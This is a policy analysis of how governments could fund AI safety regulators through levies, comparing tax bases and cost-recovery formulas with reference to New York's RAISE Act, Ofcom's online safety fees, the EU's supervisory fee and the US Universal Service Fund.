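The last column assumes that B's AI business is as profitable as the rest of the company. If the AI business made a loss, B would owe nothing under a levy on AI profits.

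Under the revenue levy, B saves $120 million a year for every percentage point of revenue it moves out of the AI category. That exceeds the combined cost of the British and American testing offices, so B could afford a long dispute over what counts as AI revenue.

Chatbot subscriptions and payments for direct access to a model are clearly AI revenue. Other revenue is harder to classify. A search engine may use a model to write answers but earn its money from the advertisements beside them. A cloud company may rent the same kind of server to an AI developer and to a supermarket for its payroll.

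Accountants can divide the revenue from a bundle among its products in proportion to their separate prices. Suppose an office software package costs $30 a month, an AI assistant costs $20, and the two together cost $40. The assistant accounts for 40 per cent of the $50 they would cost separately, so $16 of the bundle's price counts as AI revenue. This method stops working if the company no longer sells the assistant on its own, because the assistant then has no separate price.

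A broad definition leaves less room for such arguments but covers many more companies. Senator Sanders's bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, covers AI data centres, the computing equipment in them, advanced robotics, and models trained with at least 10^25 operations. Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* objects that this would include Tesla, Waymo, Nvidia and Dell. The bill uses revenue only to decide which companies must hand over shares. A revenue levy with the same definition would charge the chipmaker for selling the chip, the data centre for renting it out, and the developer for selling the model that runs on it.

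A government could instead apply the charge to all the revenue of any group that has trained a large model. B would owe the full $12 billion and could not reduce it by reclassifying revenue. But most of the charge would fall on advertising and software that may pose no serious risk, and B could escape most of it by selling its AI business.

#### When one company resells another's model

Suppose a developer charges a software company $100 for access to a model, and the software company builds the model into a product that it sells for $150. A 3 per cent levy on both sales takes $3 and then $4.50, a total of $7.50. A company that made the same product with its own model would pay only $4.50. The levy would therefore favour large companies that make both the model and the product.

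This could happen under Casar's bill, which covers companies that develop large models and companies that sell access to them, according to PolicyRisk's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*. Much would depend on the Treasury's rules.

Brookings' *The future of tax policy* recommends taxing retail sales and exempting sales between businesses. That makes sense for a general tax that should not discourage investment. A safety levy with the same exemption would not cover sales to a bank that uses a model to write its code or a drug company that uses one in its laboratory, and some of the most serious risks may come from professional uses like these.

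A better remedy is to give resellers credit for what the developer has already paid. The software company would owe $4.50, deduct the developer's $3 and pay $1.50. Value added tax works in a similar way, and businesses in most countries already keep the invoices it requires. The law would also have to define a reseller's revenue. If a customer pays a cloud company $100, of which $80 goes to the developer, the cloud company might report revenue of $100 or only its $20 commission.

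Even a well-drafted revenue levy misses models that earn nothing. A developer might keep its most capable model for its own researchers, as companies often do before a release. An accident during internal use could be as serious as one at a customer's office, but the model would have no revenue to charge.

### Computing

A computing levy charges for the arithmetic that a company's chips do when they train or run a model. Engineers count this in operations, which are single calculations such as adding or multiplying two numbers. They calculate the total for a training run by multiplying the number of chips by their speed, the time they run and the share of their capacity in use. For example, 100,000 chips that can each do 10^15 operations a second, working at 40 per cent of capacity, reach New York's threshold of 10^26 operations in about 29 days.

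At $1 for every 10^18 operations, a developer would owe $100 million for a run of 10^26 operations. If it rented the chips, an auditor could check the number of chips and the hours against the cloud company's bills. The share of the chips' capacity that the run used would probably have to come from the developer's own logs, and a developer that reported 30 per cent when the true figure was 40 would cut its bill by a quarter.

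In *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) prefer a tax on tokens but accept that computing may be easier to audit. Cloud companies already record how much computing their customers use and whether it is for training models or running them. A developer that owns its data centres has no cloud company to check its figures.

Of these bases, the computing used to train a model has the closest link to risk. Lawmakers, including those behind the EU's AI Act, already use it as a rough guide to how capable a model is. A developer would owe the charge before it sold the model, and even if it gave the model away.

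The link between computing and a model's output or danger weakens as methods improve. Irwin and colleagues imagine a model that writes the code for a website and later does the same job with half the operations. The tax on running it would halve although its output had not changed. Likewise, if the developer learned to train an equally dangerous model with half the computing, it would owe $50 million instead of $100 million. Sanders's bill requires the Treasury to adjust its 10^25 threshold every year for such changes. Officials would also have to adjust the rate of a computing levy, which would require estimating how quickly training was becoming more efficient.

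A charge on training also produces uneven income, since a developer might do one enormous run this year and none the next. A charge on the computing used to run models would bring in steadier income. Companies could avoid either charge by moving the work abroad, unless the law also covered computing done abroad for models sold in the country.

Electricity is a cruder measure because it doesn't distinguish training a frontier model from storing photographs, but data centres already have meters for it. Representative Andrea Salinas, an Oregon Democrat, has proposed a tax of 1 cent per kilowatt-hour on data centres with more than 1 megawatt of capacity. According to Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*, she expects it to raise $1.76 billion a year, which implies 176 billion kilowatt-hours of taxed electricity.

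### Tokens

Casar argues in an article for *The American Prospect* that a government could tax tokens because AI companies already count them. But companies use different tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, and the same sentence can produce 10 tokens in one and 13 in another. Under a fixed charge per token, two companies could therefore owe different amounts for the same answer. The count also varies between languages.

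A company could also halve a charge on tokens by redesigning its tokenizer so that each token covered twice as much text. Casar's bill guards against this with its alternative charge on revenue. In his article, he suggested measuring computing alongside tokens for the same purpose.

Companies also sell AI in units other than tokens. *Token-as-a-Utility* reports that some customers buy reserved capacity or priority service, and that earlier research has not produced a measure of consumption that works across companies. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, president of the American Action Forum, a think tank, doubts that anyone can define a token firmly enough to tax it. He told Bloomberg Tax, "if you can't identify the base of a tax, you're in trouble."

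Tokens are also hard to audit when customers never see them. Some models write long working notes before they answer, and only the developer knows how long these are. Irwin and colleagues propose that cloud companies first try to verify the count from outside the model. If that failed, the government would charge a standard amount based on average use of that kind of model. As a last resort, auditors would inspect how the model produced its text. Irwin and colleagues concede that the first two methods are unsolved problems, so governments would need the inspections from the start. They still rate token taxes as highly auditable, which seems optimistic.

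Falling prices make a fixed charge per token hard to set. Suppose a million tokens cost $10 and the levy adds 10 cents, or 1 per cent. If the price falls to 10 cents, the levy doubles what customers pay. The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, estimates that prices fell roughly 200-fold a year for two years running. At that rate, the levy would go from 1 per cent of the price to 200 per cent in one year. That figure may be too high for many kinds of use, but even with a tenfold annual fall, the levy would reach 200 per cent of the price in less than three years.

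A small charge per token also adds up quickly. Tom Steyer, a Democratic candidate for governor of California, proposed charging large corporate users "a fraction of a cent" for each unit of data that large AI companies process. If that meant a hundredth of a cent per token, the charge would be $100 per million tokens, ten times the price in the example above.

Casar's bill charges a percentage of the tokens' value, which avoids both problems. For tokens that a company sells, the result is almost the same as a revenue levy. But PolicyRisk's summary describes a charge on the fair market value of all tokens processed, which could include free services and a developer's own use. Someone would then have to estimate what those tokens would have sold for.

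#### Open-weight models and private machines

The developer of an open-weight model publishes the numbers that make it work, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it without buying tokens, whether on a laptop or on a company's own servers. Irwin and colleagues call this a core problem for their plan. They suggest research into an international register of advanced chips and into chips that can report how their owners use them. A register might reveal a company with thousands of chips, but it would do little about small models on ordinary computers.

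Casar's bill would charge a company that deploys an open-weight model if it uses the model to reduce workforce costs, according to the Office of Rep. Greg Casar. That suits a tax about jobs, but it would do nothing about a criminal gang that uses an open-weight model to write malicious software, because the gang is unlikely to report its use. A safety levy would do better to charge the developer for training the model, when there is still one identifiable company to bill.

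The AI Daily Brief warns that customers will switch to foreign providers if only American ones pay. Irwin and colleagues would base the charge on where the customer is, as digital services taxes do, so a foreign provider would owe the same as a domestic one. Collecting the money could still be difficult if the provider had no office or assets in the country.

### Shares

A levy on equity takes part of a company's ownership instead of cash. Under Sanders's bill, a company with 1 billion shares would issue another 1 billion to the government, which would then own half. An investor's 10 per cent stake would shrink to 5 per cent, a loss called dilution. The company pays no cash, so the levy works as well on Company A as on Company B.

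A safety levy could be far smaller. To give the government 1 per cent, the same company would issue about 10.1 million shares. If the company were worth $1 trillion, that stake would be worth $10 billion. Sanders's bill allows annual payments of 5 per cent of the fund's value, before administrative costs. At that rate the stake would provide $500 million a year, more than five times what the British and American offices cost.

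Companies that make losses rarely pay dividends, and the bill prohibits payments that would require the fund to sell shares. LPE Project expects the fund to sell some regularly anyway, and a safety institution would probably depend on those sales in its early years.

The government can collect a fixed percentage of a company's shares without knowing what the company is worth, but it needs a valuation to work out the annual payments. For companies without a stock market listing, the bill allows the Treasury to use the latest transaction price, an appraisal or another reasonable method, with a new valuation at least once a year. The latest transaction price can overstate the company's value. If an investor pays $1 billion for 0.1 per cent of a company, the price implies a value of $1 trillion, but the investor may have paid extra for a promise to be repaid before everyone else.

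Issuing more shares later would dilute the government's stake, so the bill taxes each new issue. If a company has 200 shares, of which the government owns 100, and sells 20 new shares to an investor, it must give the government another 20. The government still owns half, and the investor owns 8.3 per cent of the company instead of 9.1 per cent. The same rule covers shares that employees receive as pay. A company could avoid the tax by borrowing, since ordinary loans fall outside the bill's definition of equity.

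The government could instead charge companies cash each year based on their market value. The Future of Humanity Institute thought this was a promising option for the Windfall Clause, because managers who pushed down the share price to reduce the charge would upset their shareholders. Addis Tax Initiative's *Beyond the Boom* makes a similar case for taxing gains in the market value of fossil fuel companies. A charge of 0.1 per cent would raise $1 billion from a company worth $1 trillion, but only $500 million if its shares lost half their value.

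Conglomerates are even harder to charge in shares than on revenue, because Company B has no separate shares in its AI business. Sanders's bill would force B to split that business off. According to Reason, the new company also could not share staff or financing with companies outside AI. Breaking up one of the world's largest companies is far too drastic if the aim is to raise $90 million for testing.

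Shares usually carry votes as well. Sanders's commission would receive the same classes of share as existing owners, vote all its shares and appoint as many directors as its stake allowed. Those directors could put public safety ahead of the company's financial interests. However, the commission could not use its votes to coordinate the conduct of competing companies, so it might be unable to delay releases across the industry.

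Companies could instead pay a safety levy in non-voting shares. The LPE Project objects that such shares give the public a financial gain but no say. This objection is serious if the levy is meant to give the public control of AI companies. But a testing institute needs only the money, and with non-voting shares it would not have to help run the companies it tests.

### Comparing the bases

None of these bases measures danger directly. Under a charge on computing or sales, two developers with equal amounts would owe the same even if one's model refused to help with weapons and the other's gave detailed instructions.

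The most practical design is probably to use training computing to decide which companies pay and AI revenue to divide the bill between them, with credits for resold models. New York's definition of a large frontier developer already combines a computing test with a revenue test, although it counts the revenue of the whole corporate group. Under the proposed design, a developer with a dangerous model and few sales would pay very little, so the law might also need a minimum charge for each large training run.

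| Base | Stability of income | Ease of avoidance | Link to risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profits | Low; nothing from companies that make losses | High, through deductions and profit shifting | Weak |
| Very large profits only | None until a company becomes enormous | Moderate; counting the whole group's profit helps | Weak |
| All revenue of an AI group | High | Moderate; the group can sell its AI business | Weak for conglomerates |
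| AI revenue only | Fairly high while sales grow | Moderate to high, through bundling and relabelling | Moderate; misses free and internal use |
| Training computing | Low; depends on a few large runs | Moderate; harder to check in a developer's own data centres | Closest, but weakens as training becomes more efficient |
| Data-centre electricity | High | Low at home, but data centres can move abroad | Weak; includes ordinary computing |
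| Fixed charge per token | Uncertain; needs frequent changes as prices fall | High, through new tokenizers and private machines | Moderate; follows use but not its purpose |
| Percentage of token value | Similar to AI revenue | Moderate to high; unsold tokens need an estimated price | Moderate; can include internal use |
| Shares, taken once | Low at first; depends on dividends and share sales | Low for a company that does only AI, higher for a conglomerate | Weak, unless the shares carry votes |
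| Annual charge on market value | Moderate; follows share prices | Low for listed companies | Weak |

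## Setting the amount by a fixed percentage or by the regulator's costs

A government can fix the percentage that companies pay and let the safety institution receive whatever that raises. Or it can start from the institution's budget and work out the percentage from that:

Rate = budget ÷ total base

Companies A and B from the earlier examples have $447 billion of revenue between them, and B makes all of their $100 billion of profit. If the budget were $90 million, about what the British and American testing offices cost together, a levy to cover it would take 0.02 per cent of the two companies' revenue or 0.09 per cent of their profits. B would pay all of the levy on profits. A fixed levy of 20 per cent on profits would raise $20 billion, about 222 times the budget.

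Under the fixed percentage, the income also changes for reasons unrelated to safety. If B's profit doubled, the levy would raise $40 billion, although the testers might have the same models to test. If B spent its whole profit on deductible chips, the levy would raise nothing and the testers would lose their jobs. Under cost recovery, the income stays at $90 million and the rate changes instead.

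A low fixed rate on revenue is a more serious alternative. At 0.02 per cent, A and B would pay $90 million this year. If their revenue grew by half every year, they would pay $683 million in five years, without a new vote in the legislature. That could be an advantage if the regulator's work grows as fast as the industry, since politicians can be slow to raise a regulator's budget. But revenue could also rise because millions more people subscribe to the same chatbot, and testing that chatbot would cost no more than before.

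Cost recovery does not determine how large the budget should be. A legislature that allows its regulator $5 million will collect $5 million, however dangerous the models are. The companies also have a direct interest in a small budget, because every dollar cut from it comes off their bills. If the regulator sets its own budget, the budget can instead be too large, because the regulator can pass the cost of its inefficiency on to the companies.

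### How much money safety bodies could spend

The EU AI Office's safety unit has just over 40 people. If each tester cost $500,000 a year, including computing and office space, $20 billion would pay for 40,000 people, nearly a thousand times as many. NIST plans to produce four more testing reports with an extra $16 million, or $4 million a report. At that price, $20 billion would pay for 5,000 reports a year, far more than the number of frontier models to test.

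New institutions also need time to hire. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, first signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. DIGIT, a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, did not announce its first full-time hire, deputy director Marc Gilman, until September, WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* reports. Department staff were already working on the law, and Hochul expected more full-time staff within weeks or months. The state attorney general's new AI enforcement unit had a leader but was still hiring in November. Money may not have been the obstacle in either case, but more of it could not have given either body an experienced team immediately.

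Computing is much easier to buy than expertise. An institution that trained its own large models to study how dangerous behaviour develops could use billions of dollars a year. The $20 billion is less than 3 per cent of what Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest in 2026. An institution could also give grants to universities, as the British one does. It could conceivably spend $20 billion a year, but a government that funded it at that level would be creating a new science agency rather than a testing office. The budget would be more than twice that of the US National Science Foundation, which had about $9 billion in 2024 for research across most of the sciences.

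If the British and American budgets doubled every year, they would reach $720 million after three years and would need nearly eight years to reach $20 billion. Doubling is fast for a public body, since each year's recruits have to train the next year's. These two offices therefore probably couldn't spend more than a few hundred million dollars a year well in the near future. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, is an encouraging example at that scale because it built an online safety staff of several hundred, although it took several years and started hiring before Parliament passed the law.

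### New York's assessment

New York chose cost recovery in section 1428 of its General Business Law (New York State Senate, *Large frontier developer disclosure*, 2026). From 1 January 2027, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model even partly in the state unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid "the required share" of the costs.

A developer is not exempt because its headquarters are outside New York. The $500 million revenue test counts revenue from any business and any place, so a small AI laboratory owned by a large retailer would meet it. The law exempts accredited colleges and universities in New York when they do academic research on AI. It also exempts Empire AI, a research computing consortium in the state.

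The disclosure statement gives the developer's names, its main address, its New York offices and three people whom the state can contact. A privately held company must also name everyone who owns at least 5 per cent of it or did so in the previous five years. The threshold for a listed company is 50 per cent, so most listed companies would have no owner to name. Developers renew the statement every two years, or sooner if a model changes ownership or the information changes materially.

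The Department of Financial Services assesses large frontier developers "in pro rata shares" for the operating expenses of administering the law, including "all direct and indirect costs". The section imposing this charge does not specify what the shares are proportional to. The department could base them on revenue, computing, the number of models or the hours its staff spend on each company, or it could charge every company the same amount. The full amending act published by the New York State Senate contains no formula for the shares and no upper limit on the total, though it allows DIGIT to make rules.

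The office could not calculate most of these shares from the required contents of the disclosure statement alone. Developers must name their owners but do not have to report their revenue, their computing or how many models they run. The office may demand further information in the statement, but it would need to do so before billing developers on any basis other than equal shares.

#### What the developers would pay for

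The law ties the charge to the cost of administering its own obligations. Large developers must send DIGIT a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months, as Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reports. At that rate, five developers would send 20 summaries a year. DIGIT must also review the critical safety incidents that developers report and, from 2028, publish an annual report. Unless incidents are frequent, a few dozen people could probably do this work.

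Large developers pay for the regulator to handle reports from others who pay nothing. Frontier developers below the revenue threshold also have to report critical incidents, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026), and members of the public can submit reports. This modest cross-subsidy spares young companies a bill they might struggle to pay, but it departs from the principle that each company pays for the work it causes.

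New York's assessment on developers is narrow. It pays for the office that reads their documents, but probably not for the attorney general's enforcement unit, because the department can charge only for administering the law and the attorney general runs a separate office. The assessment also did not fund the launch of the research centre at Binghamton University that will test developers' systems. The centre started with a $30 million gift from donors led by a former student, Tom Secunda, and $25 million from the state, according to the State University of New York (SUNY, 2026).

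The assessment could rise if the office takes on more duties. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) describes a proposed second law that would give regulators more authority to scrutinise how companies develop models, require audits by state-licensed auditors and perhaps limit the computing that companies use. If the legislature added extra duties to the same article of state law, the department could include their cost in the next assessment under section 1428, without a new tax. Auditors' fees would be separate from the assessment if companies hired the auditors directly.

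#### Penalties and registration

A developer that fails to file a statement, or to correct false information in one, faces a civil penalty of $1,000 a day, after notice and a hearing. A full year of penalties comes to $365,000, less than 0.1 per cent of the smallest covered company's revenue.

The daily penalty does not apply to late payment, for which the office can instead levy "an amount equal to the assessments owed". This could mean only the unpaid bill, in which case a company loses nothing by paying late, or an additional charge of the same size, in which case it pays double. DIGIT would do well to clarify this in its rules before a dispute arises.

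National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* distinguishes these penalties from the much larger ones that the attorney general can seek in court. The larger penalties cover missing documents, false statements, unreported incidents and breaches of a developer's own safety framework. They don't cover failure to pay the assessment, but they might cover a missing disclosure statement, since they apply to any document a developer must transmit under the law.

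A stronger threat is that a developer cannot lawfully operate a frontier model in New York until it has paid. How the state would enforce this is unclear. The Paypers reports that a spokesperson declined to say what the state might do about companies that do not register.

DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, so at the start of December developers had a month left to register. Federal attempts to override state AI laws had not stopped the process, and none had become a statute, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The office must publish a list of the developers that file, which will show for the first time how many companies share the cost. National Law Review's guide says assessment payments "require attention" but gives no amount, so developers preparing their 2027 budgets would have had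 to guess.

#### The department's method for virtual currency firms

The same department already charges companies that hold its licence to deal in virtual currencies such as bitcoin, and it bases the charge on its total spending on supervising them. Blockworks' *NY Wants Crypto Startups To Pay 5 Times Per Year for BitLicense* reports that the department did not indicate the likely amounts when it proposed the charge.

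According to CryptoSlate's *Crypto Law Profile*, the department charges each company a regulatory component, which reflects the basic cost of an examination, and a supervisory component, which depends on the company's size. The department classes each company as small, medium or large by the value of the currency it holds for customers, and again by the number of its New York transactions. The company pays four quarterly estimates over the state's financial year, which runs from April to March, and receives a final bill or credit once the actual costs are known.

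The department could copy much of this for AI. Size categories are less precise than exact revenue figures, but they leave less to argue about, because most small changes in a company's accounts would not move it into another category. If the department also kept the same billing year, its first AI assessment would cover only January to March 2027. If annual costs were $20 million, the developers would together owe $5 million for that period.

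### Dividing a $20 million budget

Suppose DIGIT's costs are $20 million a year and five developers register. A and B are the companies from the earlier examples. C has $50 billion of revenue, D has $2 billion and E has $1 billion, bringing the total for all five companies to $500 billion. A tenth of B's revenue comes from AI, while the other four companies sell only AI.

With equal shares, each company pays $4 million. With revenue shares, each pays 0.004 per cent of its revenue, which is $20 million divided by the companies' total revenue of $500 billion. If only AI revenue counts, the total falls to $140 billion and the rate rises to about 0.014 per cent. The last column uses a method like the one for virtual currency firms, with invented amounts. Every company pays $1 million, plus $8 million if it is large, $3 million if it is medium or $500,000 if it is small.

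| Company | Group revenue | Equal shares | By group revenue | By AI revenue | Flat charge plus size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $47 billion | $4 million | $1.88 million | $6.71 million | $4 million |
| B | $400 billion | $4 million | $16 million | $5.71 million | $9 million |
| C | $50 billion | $4 million | $2 million | $7.14 million | $4 million |
| D | $2 billion | $4 million | $80,000 | $290,000 | $1.5 million |
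| E | $1 billion | $4 million | $40,000 | $140,000 | $1.5 million |

If each company publishes one safety framework and sends four summaries a year, equal shares come closest to matching the work each one causes. But small companies would pay a larger share of their revenue: 0.4 per cent for E, compared with 0.001 per cent for B. A developer with $499 million of revenue would owe nothing and one with $501 million would owe $4 million, so a growing company would have reason to stay just below the threshold for another year.

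With group revenue as the measure, that jump almost disappears, but B pays 80 per cent of the budget. B could fairly object that most of its bill is based on revenue from selling advertisements, which DIGIT does not supervise. With AI revenue as the measure, B saves more than $10 million and the other four make up the difference, including an extra $4.83 million from A.

Under a fixed percentage, the government loses whatever a company avoids paying, but when the budget is fixed, the company's competitors have to pay it instead. The other developers would therefore have a strong reason to check B's definition of AI revenue, and to sue if the department accepted one that favoured B. They may also understand B's business better than a small state office does.

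Equal shares also depend on the number of payers. If A and C merged, there would be four equal shares of $5 million. The merged company would pay $5 million instead of $8 million, and B, D and E would each pay $1 million more, although nothing about them had changed. Under either kind of revenue share, the merger would not change anyone's bill.

The flat charge plus a charge for size is probably the most sensible of the four. Every developer would pay something, because every developer causes some work, and the department would not have to argue over every dollar of revenue. The weights would still be a political choice, since nobody can prove that a large company causes $8 million of extra work rather than $6 million.

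### Ofcom's online safety fees

Ofcom enforces the Online Safety Act 2023, under which social networks, search engines and similar services must protect users from illegal content and children from harmful material. The Act allows Ofcom to recover the cost of this work from the larger providers. The fees must cover that cost without exceeding it, and Ofcom carries any surplus or shortfall forward to the next year.

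A provider pays if it earns at least £250 million worldwide from the parts of its services that the Act regulates, which is called its qualifying revenue. Providers with less than £10 million of this revenue from the UK are exempt. Ofcom sets the percentage that providers pay, called the tariff, by dividing its costs by the payers' combined qualifying revenue.

In 2025 Ofcom estimated that the tariff would be about 0.02 to 0.03 per cent. At that rate, a provider with £1 billion of qualifying revenue would owe £200,000 to £300,000. If the same provider made a profit of £150 million, a 20 per cent profits levy would take £30 million, at least a hundred times as much. At the £250 million threshold the fee would be only £50,000 to £75,000, so crossing the threshold would add very little to a provider's costs. New York could avoid the $4 million jump in the same way.

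Because the fee is based on worldwide revenue, a platform cannot lower it by moving revenue out of Britain, but providers can end up paying very different shares of their British revenue. If two providers each have £1 billion of qualifying revenue, one entirely from Britain and the other with only £20 million from Britain, both owe £250,000 at a rate of 0.025 per cent. That is 1.25 per cent of the international provider's British revenue, fifty times the share that the domestic one pays. A state such as New York would have the same problem if it divided its costs among companies according to their worldwide revenue, since a Californian company and a Chinese one might do very different amounts of business there.

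Providers also have to separate regulated revenue from the rest on a just and reasonable basis, which can cause the same disputes over bundled products as separating out AI revenue does. But a low rate gives companies less reason to fight over definitions. At a tariff of 0.025 per cent, moving £100 million out of the regulated category saves only £25,000, which would barely cover the legal fees.

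The first charging year runs from April 2026 to March 2027, about two and a half years after the Act became law. In the meantime, Ofcom paid for its online safety work from radio spectrum licence fees, and the Act lets it recover those early costs from the platforms later. New York's law has no such provision. Its department has been preparing since early 2026, and it is uncertain whether "administering the obligations" covers work done before they took effect.

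### The EU's supervisory fee

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to deal with illegal content and wider risks to society. The European Commission directly supervises the largest platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and charges them an annual fee to cover the cost.

Like Ofcom, the Commission bases its fee on its estimated costs, but it divides them among services mainly according to how many users each has. It then caps each provider's fee at 0.05 per cent of the provider's worldwide net income (profit after tax) for the previous year. Meta's net income was $23.2 billion in 2022, so its fee for 2023 could not exceed $11.6 million.

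A company that makes no profit has a cap of zero. Amazon lost $2.7 billion in 2022, so it could owe nothing for 2023, although its European shop was large enough to need supervision. The Commission divides any amount above a provider's cap among providers that have not reached theirs. Meta objected that profitable companies were therefore paying for the supervision of unprofitable ones, including some that might create more work for the Commission.

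The rule would work worse for AI, because several leading developers spend more than they earn. In the example of A and B, A would pay nothing and B would pay at most $50 million. B would fund all of a $20 million budget, but taxpayers would have to cover the remaining $40 million of a $90 million budget. A cap based on revenue would protect companies from excessive bills while still charging those that make losses.

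#### The General Court's rulings

Meta and TikTok challenged their fees for 2023, and on 10 September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the Commission's decisions against both. The Court objected to the kind of legal act the Commission had used to set out its method for counting users.

Each company's fee depends partly on its number of users, so the Court regarded the method of counting them as an essential part of the fee. The Digital Services Act required the Commission to set such rules in a delegated act, a general regulation that the European Parliament and the member states can block. The Commission had instead set out the method in the individual decisions that told each company, including Meta and TikTok, what it owed.

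The companies did not get their money back at once, because the Court kept the effects of the annulled decisions in place for up to 12 months after the judgments became final, while the Commission corrected the fault. The Commission called this a formal correction to its procedure. It could put the method in a delegated act and issue new decisions, perhaps for similar amounts. Even so, a regulator that depended on these fees would have spent two years unsure whether it could keep them.

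The ruling is not binding in New York, where the law is different. But the Department of Financial Services' statute mentions pro rata shares without defining them, so the department would invite a similar complaint if it first explained its formula on the invoices. It would be safer to publish a draft rule, let the developers comment and then send the bills, especially as the law already gives DIGIT the power to make rules.

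### The Universal Service Fund

The Universal Service Fund in the United States shows how companies must pay a higher percentage of their revenue to cover the same costs when that revenue shrinks. The fund subsidises telephone and internet service for rural areas, poor households, schools, libraries and rural health clinics. Telecommunications companies pay a percentage of their revenue from interstate and international services. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sets the percentage every quarter by dividing the fund's expected costs by the companies' expected revenue, with some adjustments.

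The rate rose from just under 6 per cent in 2000 to about 36 per cent by mid-2025. The fund's costs had grown, but the base had also shrunk because people stopped paying for long-distance calls and moved to internet services whose revenue mostly does not count. In round figures, a fund that needs $8 billion a year can charge 10 per cent when the base is $80 billion, but has to charge 32 per cent if the base falls to $25 billion.

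A high rate also encourages companies to shrink the base further. A company that reclassifies $100 million of telephone revenue as internet revenue saves $6 million at a rate of 6 per cent and $36 million at 36 per cent. Each successful reclassification raises the rate for everyone else, which makes the next one more attractive. The FCC could break this cycle by charging broadband revenue too, but broadband companies and their customers would then pay a charge that they now avoid.

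A safety levy would start from a much better position because its budget would be small and the industry is growing fast. If the five New York developers doubled their revenue and DIGIT still cost $20 million, the rate would fall from 0.004 to 0.002 per cent. The weak point is the definition of who pays. As training becomes more efficient, developers' newest models could fall below New York's computing threshold while DIGIT's costs stayed much the same.

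#### The Supreme Court's ruling

Consumers' Research, a conservative advocacy group, argued that the fund was unconstitutional because Congress had given the FCC its power to tax without setting a rate or a maximum. The Supreme Court rejected this argument six to three in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* in June 2025. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that Congress had given the FCC enough guidance. The law requires the FCC to collect what is "sufficient" for the programmes that Congress describes, and the majority read that word as setting both a minimum and a maximum.

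The challengers wanted the statute to set a numerical limit, but a maximum of $1 trillion would have met their demand without restraining the FCC at all. A well-defined list of tasks can limit a regulator more tightly, because the regulator cannot collect money for anything else.

The group also objected that a private non-profit company, the Universal Service Administrative Company, works out the fund's financial needs. The majority accepted the arrangement because the company only advises the FCC, which makes the decisions. Justice Neil Gorsuch, joined by Justices Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito, dissented.

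The ruling makes cost recovery a realistic option for a federal safety levy. Congress could tell an agency to charge AI developers for the cost of testing their models without setting a percentage, as long as the law described the testing clearly enough to limit the charge. A law that only told the agency to raise money for "AI safety" would be much more vulnerable to a legal challenge. The decision does not settle whether New York could do the same, because the state's constitution governs how its legislature may delegate power.

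A lawful formula also would not protect the payers from a sudden change in the base. If B stopped training and running frontier models, the group revenue subject to the charge would fall from $500 billion to the $100 billion earned by the other four developers. To raise the same $20 million, the department would have to multiply the rate by five, and A's bill would rise from $1.88 million to $9.4 million. A statute could reduce such increases by limiting how much any company's share may rise in one year and letting the state cover the gap until the next budget.

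## How earmarked industry funds keep or lose their purpose

A levy with a sensible base and a fair formula can still leave a safety institution short of money. After a company pays, the collecting agency usually credits the payment to a dedicated account. The legislature then releases some or all of the balance, and the institution spends what it receives. Governments can divert or delay the money at each of these steps.

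The account protects the money less than its name suggests. When an American federal trust fund holds more than it needs, the Treasury borrows the cash, spends it on other things and gives the fund government bonds in return. The bonds are safe and earn interest. But when the fund wants to spend, the government has to find the cash again by taxing, borrowing or cutting something else, so it always has a reason to delay the spending.

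Some state governments spend earmarked money on other things. Telephone customers in most American states pay a small charge to support the 911 emergency service, and the Federal Communications Commission reports every year on states that divert the revenue. It has repeatedly named New York. That is a poor precedent for the state's assessment on AI developers, although the new law ties the assessment to what the state spends administering the law.

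Money is most easily held up when the legislature has to release it. If a levy raises $90 million a year and the legislature releases only $50 million, after five years the account will hold $200 million plus interest, and the institution will have received no more than it would have from a $50 million levy. New York's constitution forbids spending state money without an appropriation, so the legislature could underfund DIGIT even after developers had paid what they owed.

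A legislature can avoid this by letting the institution spend the levy as it comes in, with no further vote. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises America's national banks, spends its fees this way. A later legislature could still repeal the arrangement, but it would have to do so openly. If it set the institution's budget each year, it could underfund the institution without anyone proposing to abolish the levy.

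### When the government cuts its own contribution

A levy can also reach the institution in full and add nothing to its budget. Suppose a testing institute receives $60 million a year from general taxation, and a new levy brings in $40 million. If the government maintains its own funding, the institute has $100 million. If the government cuts its funding to $20 million, the institute still has $60 million, and the government has $40 million more to spend elsewhere. Economists call this substitution. An auditor who checked only the earmarked account would find nothing wrong, because every dollar of the levy went to the institute.

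It is hard to prove that a government has substituted levy money for public funding, because nobody knows what it would have spent without the levy. The British AI Security Institute's budget is already falling, so if the UK introduced a levy and ministers then halved the institute's public funding, they could claim they would have made the cut anyway.

Relieving taxpayers is the purpose of a levy meant to make AI companies pay for their own supervision, but it is a failure if the levy's supporters promised more testing. In that case the law needs to set a minimum for public funding, with a penalty for going below it. Under American law, for example, the drug regulator may collect fees from drug companies only if Congress keeps up its own funding. With a minimum of $60 million in the example above, a government that cut its share to $59 million would lose the $40 million levy as well. The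 minimum should also rise with prices, since inflation of 3 per cent a year would otherwise reduce its value by about a quarter in ten years.

### Britain's gambling levy

Britain's levy on gambling companies is the newest of the three funds examined here, and probably the closest in purpose to a safety levy. It charges the industry for researching, preventing and treating the harm its products can cause.

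Ministers had the power to impose such a levy from 2005 but did not use it for almost twenty years. Instead, the Gambling Commission, which regulates the industry, required each operator to give money every year to organisations working on gambling harm, but it had no power to set the amount. According to the *Government response to the consultation on the structure, distribution and governance* (2024), contributions varied widely, many operators did not pay their fair share, and the four largest provided the vast majority of the money.

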